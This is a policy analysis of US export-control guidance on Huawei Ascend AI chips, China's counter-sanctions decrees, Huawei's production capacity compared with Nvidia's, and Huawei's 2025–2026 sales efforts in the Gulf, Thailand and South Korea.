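The guidance was one of three documents BIS published that day. The others dealt with smuggling and the use of American chips for Chinese AI models. In the press release announcing them, BIS made a much stronger claim about Ascend chips than it did in the guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quoted the release's original text, in which BIS stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls.

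The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon replaced that sentence. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated release to 16 May, though the release still carries the date 13 May. The version now on the BIS website, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

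The original sentence overstated the law. A person breaches GP10 only by dealing with an item that they know is connected to a violation. Huawei also sells small Ascend chips, used in cameras and other devices, that are far below the 3A090 thresholds. The new sentence removed the claim that every use of every Ascend chip was illegal. It also extended the warning to chips from other Chinese companies.

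The change had no effect on anyone's legal obligations, because a press release cannot create or remove them. BIS kept the guidance in place, including its presumption, its list of chips and its worldwide scope. The guidance is addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad", and the new wording did not give them permission to use Ascend chips outside the United States.

The revision did change what American officials had publicly committed to. Under the original sentence, BIS would have been ignoring an admitted violation whenever it took no action against an Ascend installation. Describing the chips as a risk let officials decide case by case whether to act. It also gave diplomats a milder text to defend just after the United States and China had concluded trade talks in Geneva.

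### China's counter-threat

China objected to the guidance both before and after BIS changed the wording of its release. On 15 May a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson accused the United States of restricting Chinese chips "on trumped-up charges" and urged it to correct its conduct, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. Chinese officials also complained to US officials that the guidance violated the consensus reached in Geneva. After the change, the ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory and still distorted the market (CGTN (2025)).

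On 21 May the ministry went beyond protest and warned that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities", according to the unofficial translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*. The 2021 law gives the Chinese government broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China.

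China added to these powers in April 2026. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes two decrees from the State Council, China's cabinet. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice identify foreign measures that improperly apply outside the foreign state's territory, and forbid people in China to comply with them. The government can put foreign companies that promote or help implement such a measure on a Malicious Entity List. It may then freeze their assets, fine them, stop them from trading or investing, and impose the same penalties on companies they control.

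Chinese companies can also sue for the damage they suffer when somebody complies with a foreign measure. Huawei might, for example, sue a business that cancelled an Ascend contract because of the guidance. Jones Day leaves open whether Chinese courts could hear such a case if the defendant has no assets in China or other suitable connection to the country. The decree also introduces criminal liability, which the earlier law did not expressly provide for, but the offences and many of the decree's main terms are not yet clearly defined.

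Decree 834, on supply-chain security, complicates the checks that BIS recommends because it restricts people from gathering supply-chain information within China in ways that violate Chinese law. A foreign buyer who asked a Chinese factory about its American licences could be following BIS's advice while attracting the attention of Chinese officials. Jones Day thinks the provision is mainly aimed at malicious collection, such as gathering evidence for foreign sanctions. But three US agencies warned in a joint advisory on 30 November 2026 that ordinary due diligence or audits could lead to penalties, according to *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026).

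China has started to use these laws, though so far in other disputes. On 2 May 2026 it issued its first blocking order, directing people to disregard American sanctions on five Chinese companies, which CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* connects to Iranian oil. According to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026), the American advisory listed two uses of Decree 835. Both times, the Ministry of Justice barred people from assisting European Union investigations, one involving the security equipment company Nuctech and the other the online retailer JD.com. Jones Day found that China placed more than 100 organisations and individuals on its sanctions lists in 2025, but that enforcement had mostly affected American defence companies.

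### Companies with business in both countries

A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could face conflicting rules if a Southeast Asian operator asked it to finance an Ascend data centre. If the bank made the loan, BIS could treat it as a breach of GP10. If it refused and cited the guidance, Chinese officials could accuse it of implementing an American measure, and Huawei might sue over the lost sale. The American advisory stated that American companies should not have to make this kind of choice, between obeying American law and protecting their staff and investments from Chinese retaliation (China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026)).

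If nobody has signed a contract yet, the bank can fairly easily decline because the borrower is too risky or the returns are too low, without mentioning the guidance. A data-centre operator can likewise choose Nvidia because its software is better. Partly for this reason, Jones Day advises companies that are changing their supply chains to avoid broad public statements. China's threat is much more serious for a company that has to cancel an existing order or stop maintaining chips it has already supplied, because the Chinese party can show a loss and ask what caused it.

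For most companies in third countries, the American threat is probably the greater of the two. An operator in Thailand may have no assets in China for a court to seize, but it is likely to depend on American chips, software or cloud customers. That balance would change for a company that bought most of its equipment from China.

### Whether the guidance is binding

The guidance does not bind anyone by itself, because BIS issued it without amending the EAR and cannot create a new offence by publishing an interpretation. GP10 and the licence requirements on which the guidance relies are binding. In a contested GP10 case, American officials would still need to connect the chips to a violation and show that the defendant knew of the violation or was aware that one was highly probable. Lichtenbaum believes that the notice has effectively settled the question of knowledge, and that a company unable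 to show that BIS authorised its chips may be liable. A defendant could reply that a general warning about a chip model proves little about the particular chips it bought.

BIS strengthened its legal position with the rule it issued in November 2026. It did not amend Part 736 of the EAR, which contains GP10, so the ban itself did not change. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over Ascend chips.

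The November rule may also apply to Ascend chips directly. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries covers 3A090 chips that fall under the EAR, and BIS believes that Huawei's chips do. If so, a Malaysian company would need a licence to import a 910C, just as it would for an Nvidia chip. In practice, it could still get the chip from Huawei without one. Nvidia will not ship without a licence, but Huawei does not have Nvidia's reasons to wait for one, so BIS would have to enforce the rule by punishing the buyer or its partners after delivery.

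### Foreign governments and the enforcement record

Punishing the buyer is especially difficult when it is a government. Prison is not a realistic penalty for a foreign ministry, and a fine would cause a diplomatic dispute and probably go unpaid. American officials would have more influence over the companies involved, such as a state-owned telecommunications operator that also uses Nvidia chips, or a bank that needs access to dollars. They could also delay the country's other chip licences or raise the purchase in trade negotiations. These methods all work better the more the country still wants from the United States.

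In September 2026, when Malaysia was considering buying Huawei's 910C chips, no government had openly refused to follow the guidance, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A State Department spokesperson responded to the reports by warning about untrusted suppliers, without naming Huawei, and pointing to the US-Malaysia trade agreement.

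As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. It has announced no well-known fine, prosecution or Entity List designation on that ground. An investigation could still be under way, because such cases can take years and usually stay confidential until they end. General leniency probably does not explain the lack of penalties. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, a September 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that penalties for export violations were rising and that Congress was considering higher fines.

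The lack of cases may have more to do with where the chips are. Most Ascends are in China, where companies use them openly and with their government's encouragement. By BIS's reasoning, any of those companies that knows about the guidance risks breaking American law, but BIS has little power over a Chinese company that has already lost access to American chips. There have been few large installations outside China to investigate. A first case would also be risky for BIS, because a defendant who contested it could make BIS prove how a particular Ascend chip was made, and a loss would weaken the warning to others.

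Without an enforcement case, the guidance mainly deters companies that have something to lose in the United States. It gives their lawyers a reason to advise against Ascend chips, and it makes it harder to find lenders, insurers and software suppliers for an Ascend project. A buyer that can get the whole system from Huawei, with Chinese finance, has much less to fear, provided that Huawei has enough chips to sell.

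## What Huawei can supply beyond China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of that of the chips Nvidia will make that year. Chinese customers would buy more Ascend chips if they could, and any exports have to come out of the same supply, so a foreign buyer has to consider how many chips Huawei can spare as well as how good they are.

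### The chips

Until 2026, Huawei's main AI chips were the 910B and the 910C. The 910B has 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The 910C, which Huawei has sold in large systems since March 2025, puts two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) in one package and has 128 GB. DeepSeek researchers found that in practice it performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, less than its specifications suggest, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank.

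The newer 950 comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech setting out Huawei's roadmap, Xu (2025) explained the split by the two stages of inference. A model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece (decode), fetching its weights from memory again for each piece. The 950PR has cheap, slow memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits decode and training.

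Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in much larger quantities. The 950PR's memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's.

| Chip | Available | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Memory | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 800 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 |
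| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits; 2,000 at 4 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits; 2,000 at 4 bits | 144 GB | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | 2,000 at 8 bits; at least 4,000 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 9.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,000 at 16 bits; 2,000 at 8 bits | 80 GB | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | about 35,000 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 22 |

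A buyer with an American licence in 2026 could order the B300, which has almost seven times the 4-bit speed of a 950 and twice the bandwidth of a 950DT. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often matters more when a chatbot is writing its answers. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times. If Epoch AI's figure predates that increase, Nvidia also offers more bandwidth per dollar.

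In a September 2026 speech, reproduced in e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, Huawei's Wang Tao said the company's next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The memory figures in the table come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960DT should match the H100's 8-bit speed with nearly three times its bandwidth, which would make it a respectable chip for running models.

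The 960 may also be faster than Huawei first promised. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what observers expected. That would cut Rubin's advantage over it from about nine times to between four and five times. The gain seems to apply only at 4 bits, because the 8-bit speed Huawei gives for a 4,096-chip system still works out to about 2,000 trillion operations a second per chip. The faster 4-bit speed would therefore help inference more than training, which usually needs higher precision. Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

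### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs over very fast links. Huawei's Atlas 900 system, which it calls a SuperPoD, joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Their combined theoretical speed is about that of 310 H100s. Wang said Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems with the 910C, up from the roughly 300 Xu reported a year earlier. This suggests the approach works well enough for Chinese customers to keep ordering.

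The Atlas 950, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and occupy 1,000 square metres. Xu claimed that it would have 56.8 times as many processors as a coming Nvidia system and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Ascend chip would provide about an eighth of the computing power of each Nvidia processor.

The chips in such a system also cannot all exchange data at full speed. Any GPU in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at the maximum rate, even when all 72 are transmitting. In the Atlas 950, chips in the same rack have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows real workloads.

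Mixture-of-experts models suit the design. They have many specialised parts, or experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips means each chip has less to store and compute, and most messages between chips are tiny. Good software can then keep most of the heavy traffic local.

The extra chips and links consume power, and large optical networks have more parts that can fail. The 4,096-chip version of the 960 system uses 5,500 optical modules of a new type where it would have needed 48,000 conventional ones, which Huawei says saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is enough to run roughly 440 H100s, based on the power figure from Sastry and colleagues, and Huawei's older designs used power on this scale just to move data. Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for Rubin as for its predecessor. A Gulf state with cheap energy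 might tolerate Huawei's power disadvantage more easily than a country with a strained grid.

A foreign government does not have to buy anything this large, since Huawei also sells the 950PR on individual cards.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Jeffrey Kessler's June 2025 ceiling of 200,000 chips for that year now looks far too low. People familiar with Huawei's plans forecast 300,000 to 400,000 at the time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI now puts the actual figure at 800,000, which the Council had used in December 2025 as its deliberately extreme case.

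Huawei could not have made most of those chips from Chinese parts alone. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts Huawei's supply of TSMC dies at about 3 million, enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs because each contains two. Kessler underestimated production, but the higher figure is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can keep making once these parts run out.

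Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 from its supply of memory, the scarcest component. For each source of memory, it estimated how much Huawei could get, decided which chip that memory would fit, and divided by the amount each chip needs. The last column below converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's rates of about 0.8 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
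|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total computing power for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year comes from chips with foreign memory.

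The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result speculative. But the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. It also fits Huawei's expected chip revenue, which China Money Network reports as about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That is about $8,000 per unit, a plausible average when half of the units are the cheaper 950PR.

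The Council on Foreign Relations instead took the high end of published production forecasts and assumed growth. It expected 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million in its aggressive case. Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between the two. Sources disagree more about individual models. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried an unconfirmed Bloomberg report that Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs for 2026, but Epoch AI believes the remaining foreign memory is enough for only 430,000.

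The forecasts for 2027 differ. The Council assumed 2 million 950s, or 4 million in the aggressive case, which equal about 1 million or 2 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would not quite reach 1 million H100-equivalents until 2028. Actual production should exceed this baseline, which excludes chips like the 950PR and smuggled memory. Still, Huawei will have to replace its foreign stockpile before its output can grow.

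### Factories and memory

Huawei depends mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make its processors. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC must print fine circuits in repeated passes on older machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for Rubin, and it wastes more silicon. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei reduced the two dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. An Ascend takes around eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

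In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that factory capacity would stop being the main obstacle to Ascend production by the end of that year. It expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and a fraction of that would be enough for millions of Ascends a year. Huawei was also building its own factories, and The Decoder reported that their capacity might match or overtake SMIC's in 2026.

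Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that China's advanced factories still cannot meet the demand for both phone processors and AI chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei's AI chips: not enough to go round"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

HBM is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and each 910C uses eight. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei would then have to rely on smugglers and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT, which have only recently started making HBM in volume.

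CXMT's growth will largely determine how many Ascends Huawei can make with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, an implausible amount, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

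### Demand at home

Huawei presented the Atlas 950 to foreign customers at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, promoting its systems as "a new option worldwide" (Huawei, 2026). By September it had shelved its global AI chip rollout, which Shilov (2026) attributed to shortages in China.

When Eric Xu announced that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, he too said that Huawei was still far from meeting Chinese demand and had no plans for a general expansion abroad. He urged its suppliers to work faster and produce more. But according to ServerNews, he also said that Huawei was supplying a limited number of customers outside China.

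Foreign buyers face competition from large Chinese orders. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 910C had sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The price of a 950PR has risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

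Nvidia sells little in China, which increases domestic demand for Ascends. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If Washington and Beijing allowed many more of these sales, Chinese companies would need fewer Ascends and Huawei would have more to export. Relaxing American controls on China could therefore help Huawei compete abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations described a related risk, that Chinese companies with plenty of H200s could build competitive data centres around the world.

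The Chinese government might also want Huawei to reserve some chips for foreign customers even while Chinese companies can't get enough. Sending a few thousand chips to a friendly government would barely reduce domestic supply and could bring diplomatic benefits. Sending a large part of the year's production abroad would be much harder to justify.

### What 5 or 10 percent would buy

Suppose Huawei exported a small share of its 2026 output, with the same mix of models as the whole. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average Nvidia chip of 2026 equals

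23,000,000 ÷ 5,900,000 = 3.9 H100s.

Dividing Huawei's exports by this number gives their equivalent in current Nvidia chips.

| Share exported | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Average 2026 Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 75,000 | 44,000 | about 11,000 |
| 10 percent | 150,000 | 88,000 | about 23,000 |

These numbers come from specifications, so they probably overstate Huawei's compute. A 5 percent share for all foreign buyers combined would be slightly less than the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-tier country. The UAE's agreement allows 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. If those chips matched the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 chips, they would provide more than twice as much compute as all the chips Huawei makes that year.

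The same 75,000 chips look more useful for government services. They could equip 75 data centres with 1,000 chips each, enough for a ministry to run a capable model for many users. Training a model like Grok 4 would be harder. Egan cites an estimate that Grok 4 took 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if one buyer obtained all 75,000 chips, matching that would take about five and a half months at peak speed, and considerably longer in practice.

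### Software and support

Buyers who can get enough Huawei chips may still find them hard to use. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit, and rarely deal with the chip directly. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch passes the work to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which includes fast routines for almost every operation a model needs. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. When CANN lacks a good routine for an operation, an engineer has to write one, or the chip runs slowly.

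Software can greatly affect how fast the same hardware runs a model. SemiAnalysis tested two programs for serving models on the same type of Nvidia rack, and one produced nearly five times as much text per second as the other. Huawei's specifications are therefore a poor guide to the performance an inexperienced buyer would get.

Training has given Ascend users the most trouble. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A foreign university or ministry that wanted to train its own large model would have less expertise than DeepSeek and would probably get less help from Huawei.

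Huawei has tried to make switching from Nvidia easier. Earlier Ascend chips processed data in large blocks, while Nvidia's GPUs divide work among many small threads, so code written for Nvidia's GPUs was hard to adapt. The 950 supports both methods. Huawei has also published much of CANN's source code so that outside developers can find and fix problems themselves.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, help more. If DeepSeek has adapted a model to Ascend, a ministry in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur can run it without repeating that work. In autumn 2026 DeepSeek also released libraries that let developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and 虎嗅网 expects this to save them rewriting and debugging. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon argues that leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago. HiSilicon has an obvious interest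 in saying so, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia for training when they can get it.

Besides the model itself, a foreign buyer would need someone to install the network and cooling, replace faulty parts, update CANN and adjust the system whenever the buyer changes models. American software companies may refuse this work because of the May 2025 guidance, so it would fall mostly to Huawei and its local partners. Huawei has long maintained telephone networks in these countries, but engineers who know how to tune AI models on Ascend are also in demand in China.

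The help also depends on which model the buyer chooses. Much of the preparation is already done for popular Chinese models, but a buyer who prefers a less common model, or wants to train one on local languages, will have to pay for more of it. Most of the leading American models cannot be downloaded. Choosing Ascend therefore pushes a government towards Chinese models too.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

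Huawei appears to be the only Chinese company making a significant effort to sell AI accelerators abroad. Its strongest domestic rival is Cambricon, and Deng (2026) expects the two to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own chips, and Iluvatar CoreX has been supplying ByteDance. None of these rivals has announced a major foreign order for accelerators.

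Other Chinese AI chipmakers have little reason to look for foreign customers while Chinese customers are short of chips. They also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so their growth would not necessarily make more chips available abroad. The American guidance covers their advanced chips too, and they lack Huawei's foreign offices and long relationships with telecommunications operators.

### Will supply catch up?

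A week after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis opposing the decision. The administration had acted partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The Council argued that Huawei was falling further behind, and that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire disputed Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

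The Council's main argument has held up better than its details. Huawei's 2025 production apparently matched the Council's extreme case, and the first Ascend to surpass the H200 is now due in early 2027 rather than late that year. Yet Huawei's share of computing power in 2026 is about what the Council predicted, because Nvidia has grown so quickly.

Those who expect faster progress tend to emphasise complete systems and factory expansion. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the effective gap is narrowing as Huawei improves its packaging, networking and software. Epoch AI also finds Huawei somewhat stronger relative to Nvidia in total memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would supply 1.4 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent as much in 2028.

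Both camps mostly compare Huawei with Nvidia, which is the right comparison for judging who can train the largest models. A third country that wants a few thousand chips cares more about whether Huawei has any left after serving China. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But a tenth of Huawei's 2030 output would exceed its entire output in 2026, and whether Huawei exported that tenth would depend on how much Chinese demand had grown by then.

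## Huawei's 2025 offers in the Gulf, Thailand and South Korea

Huawei's first known campaign to sell Ascend chips abroad became public in July 2025, two months after BIS warned companies worldwide against using them. Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025) reported that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In December, Huawei began promoting newer chips in South Korea. No completed sale in any of the four countries is publicly known.

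### The July 2025 offers

Huawei offered the 910B, the older of its two main AI chips at the time, in quantities in the low thousands, according to Bloomberg's sources. Bloomberg's report, which the financial website Advisor Perspectives republished, relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources and leaves the exact size of each offer unclear. Huawei also proposed remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that uses the better 910C.

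Huawei was not ready to export the 910C because it had too few of them. One person familiar with Huawei's thinking said the company was concentrating on Chinese customers that could not buy the best American chips. This made commercial sense because those customers had few alternatives. A buyer in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, would compare any Ascend with the Nvidia chips it expected to receive.

The 910C combines two dies and the 910B has one, so a 910B should reach about half the 910C's peak speed, or 40 percent of an H100's. An order of 3,000 would therefore equal

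3,000 × 0.4 = 1,200 H100s.

That is enough to run chatbots for several ministries or support a university's research. Even at peak speed, it would take more than a decade to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

The offers were also tiny compared with Huawei's output, since 3,000 chips is less than half a percent of the Ascends that Epoch AI estimates it made in 2025. Huawei could have offered more by making Chinese customers wait, so the small offers reflected its priorities as well as its shortages.

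Bloomberg's sources said that potential buyers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open. One person described talks with the government's Saudi Data & AI Authority (SDAIA) as advanced, though an SDAIA spokesperson said only that the matter was outside its current scope.

The state of the Thai talks was unclear, and no deal has been reported since. Thailand's AI projects relied on Nvidia, and companies there could still import its chips without a licence, although the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to change that. Huawei was therefore offering Thai buyers an older chip while they could still import better ones from Nvidia.

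### South Korea

Huawei promoted its chips more openly in South Korea. Balian Wang, the head of Huawei Korea, told a press conference in Seoul on 26 December 2025 that the company wanted to give Koreans "a second option beyond Nvidia" (Asia Business Daily, *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year*). According to Financial News, Huawei planned to sell the new Ascend 950 series in 2026, along with the servers, networks, storage and software needed to use it.

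By July 2026 Huawei Korea had signed a distributor and was preparing technical training and a pricing policy for a fourth-quarter launch, according to *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (roughly, "Huawei AI servers to land in Korea in the fourth quarter, challenging Nvidia") (정, 2026). The research firm TrendForce adds that the planned range included both versions of the 950 and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and that Huawei was considering a brand name just for South Korea.

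Huawei's main selling point was price. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* reports a claim of three times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at a quarter of the cost. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to satisfy American export controls. Korean companies can buy the much faster B300, so the comparison with the H20 is little help to them in choosing a chip.

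The shortage in China then led Huawei to shelve its global rollout in September. Huawei was still supplying a few foreign customers in October, so a small Korean sale remains possible, but the company has not named a Korean buyer.

### American chips for the same Gulf buyers

While Huawei was offering a few thousand chips, the Gulf states were negotiating for far more from American companies. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the state-backed Emirati company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, and work was starting on the first gigawatt.

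That first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and its main user will be OpenAI. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports that the first 200 megawatts would use Nvidia's GB300 servers, which TrendForce estimates draw about 140 kilowatts for every 72 chips. The opening phase alone would therefore hold about

200,000 ÷ 140 × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips.

Bloomberg put the total for the UAE and Saudi Arabia at well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. But in July 2025 the Commerce Department had not yet approved shipments under the multibillion-dollar deals announced in May. Huawei was approaching the Gulf states while they were still waiting for these chips.

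The first UAE licences, issued in the autumn, covered projects by American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle but excluded Emirati companies like G42. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* attributes part of the delay to negotiations over what the UAE would invest in the United States. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had complained publicly about the wait a week earlier.

On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved sales to Gulf companies themselves, authorising G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If Huawei had sold one of them 3,000 910Bs, that company's full allowance of American chips would still have had more than 50 times as much memory, and an even larger multiple of the low-precision computing power.

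The 35,000 chips authorised for each company are a modest number by Gulf standards. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that one gigawatt of computing requires roughly 500,000, so each authorisation covers about 7 percent of that. The institute considers the authorisations more important as a precedent for larger sales later.

Deliveries have been slow. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the ambassador confirmed the arrival of a first batch of Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the original deal. The embassy still expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open in 2026. But The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is quietly changing its plans for the campus because the Iran war made officials reconsider where and how to build critical infrastructure.

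In Saudi Arabia, Humain was serving customers with AMD chips by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Installation was to start in the fourth quarter and continue in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Much of the computing the Gulf obtains from the United States will thus serve American companies.

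### What the Gulf states gave in return

The Commerce Department made the November authorisations conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and the Middle East Institute was still urging it to do so in January 2026. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the broader agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia include terms against diverting American technology to adversaries. Microsoft's Brad Smith said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own UAE licences, so the conditions for Gulf companies were probably at least as strict.

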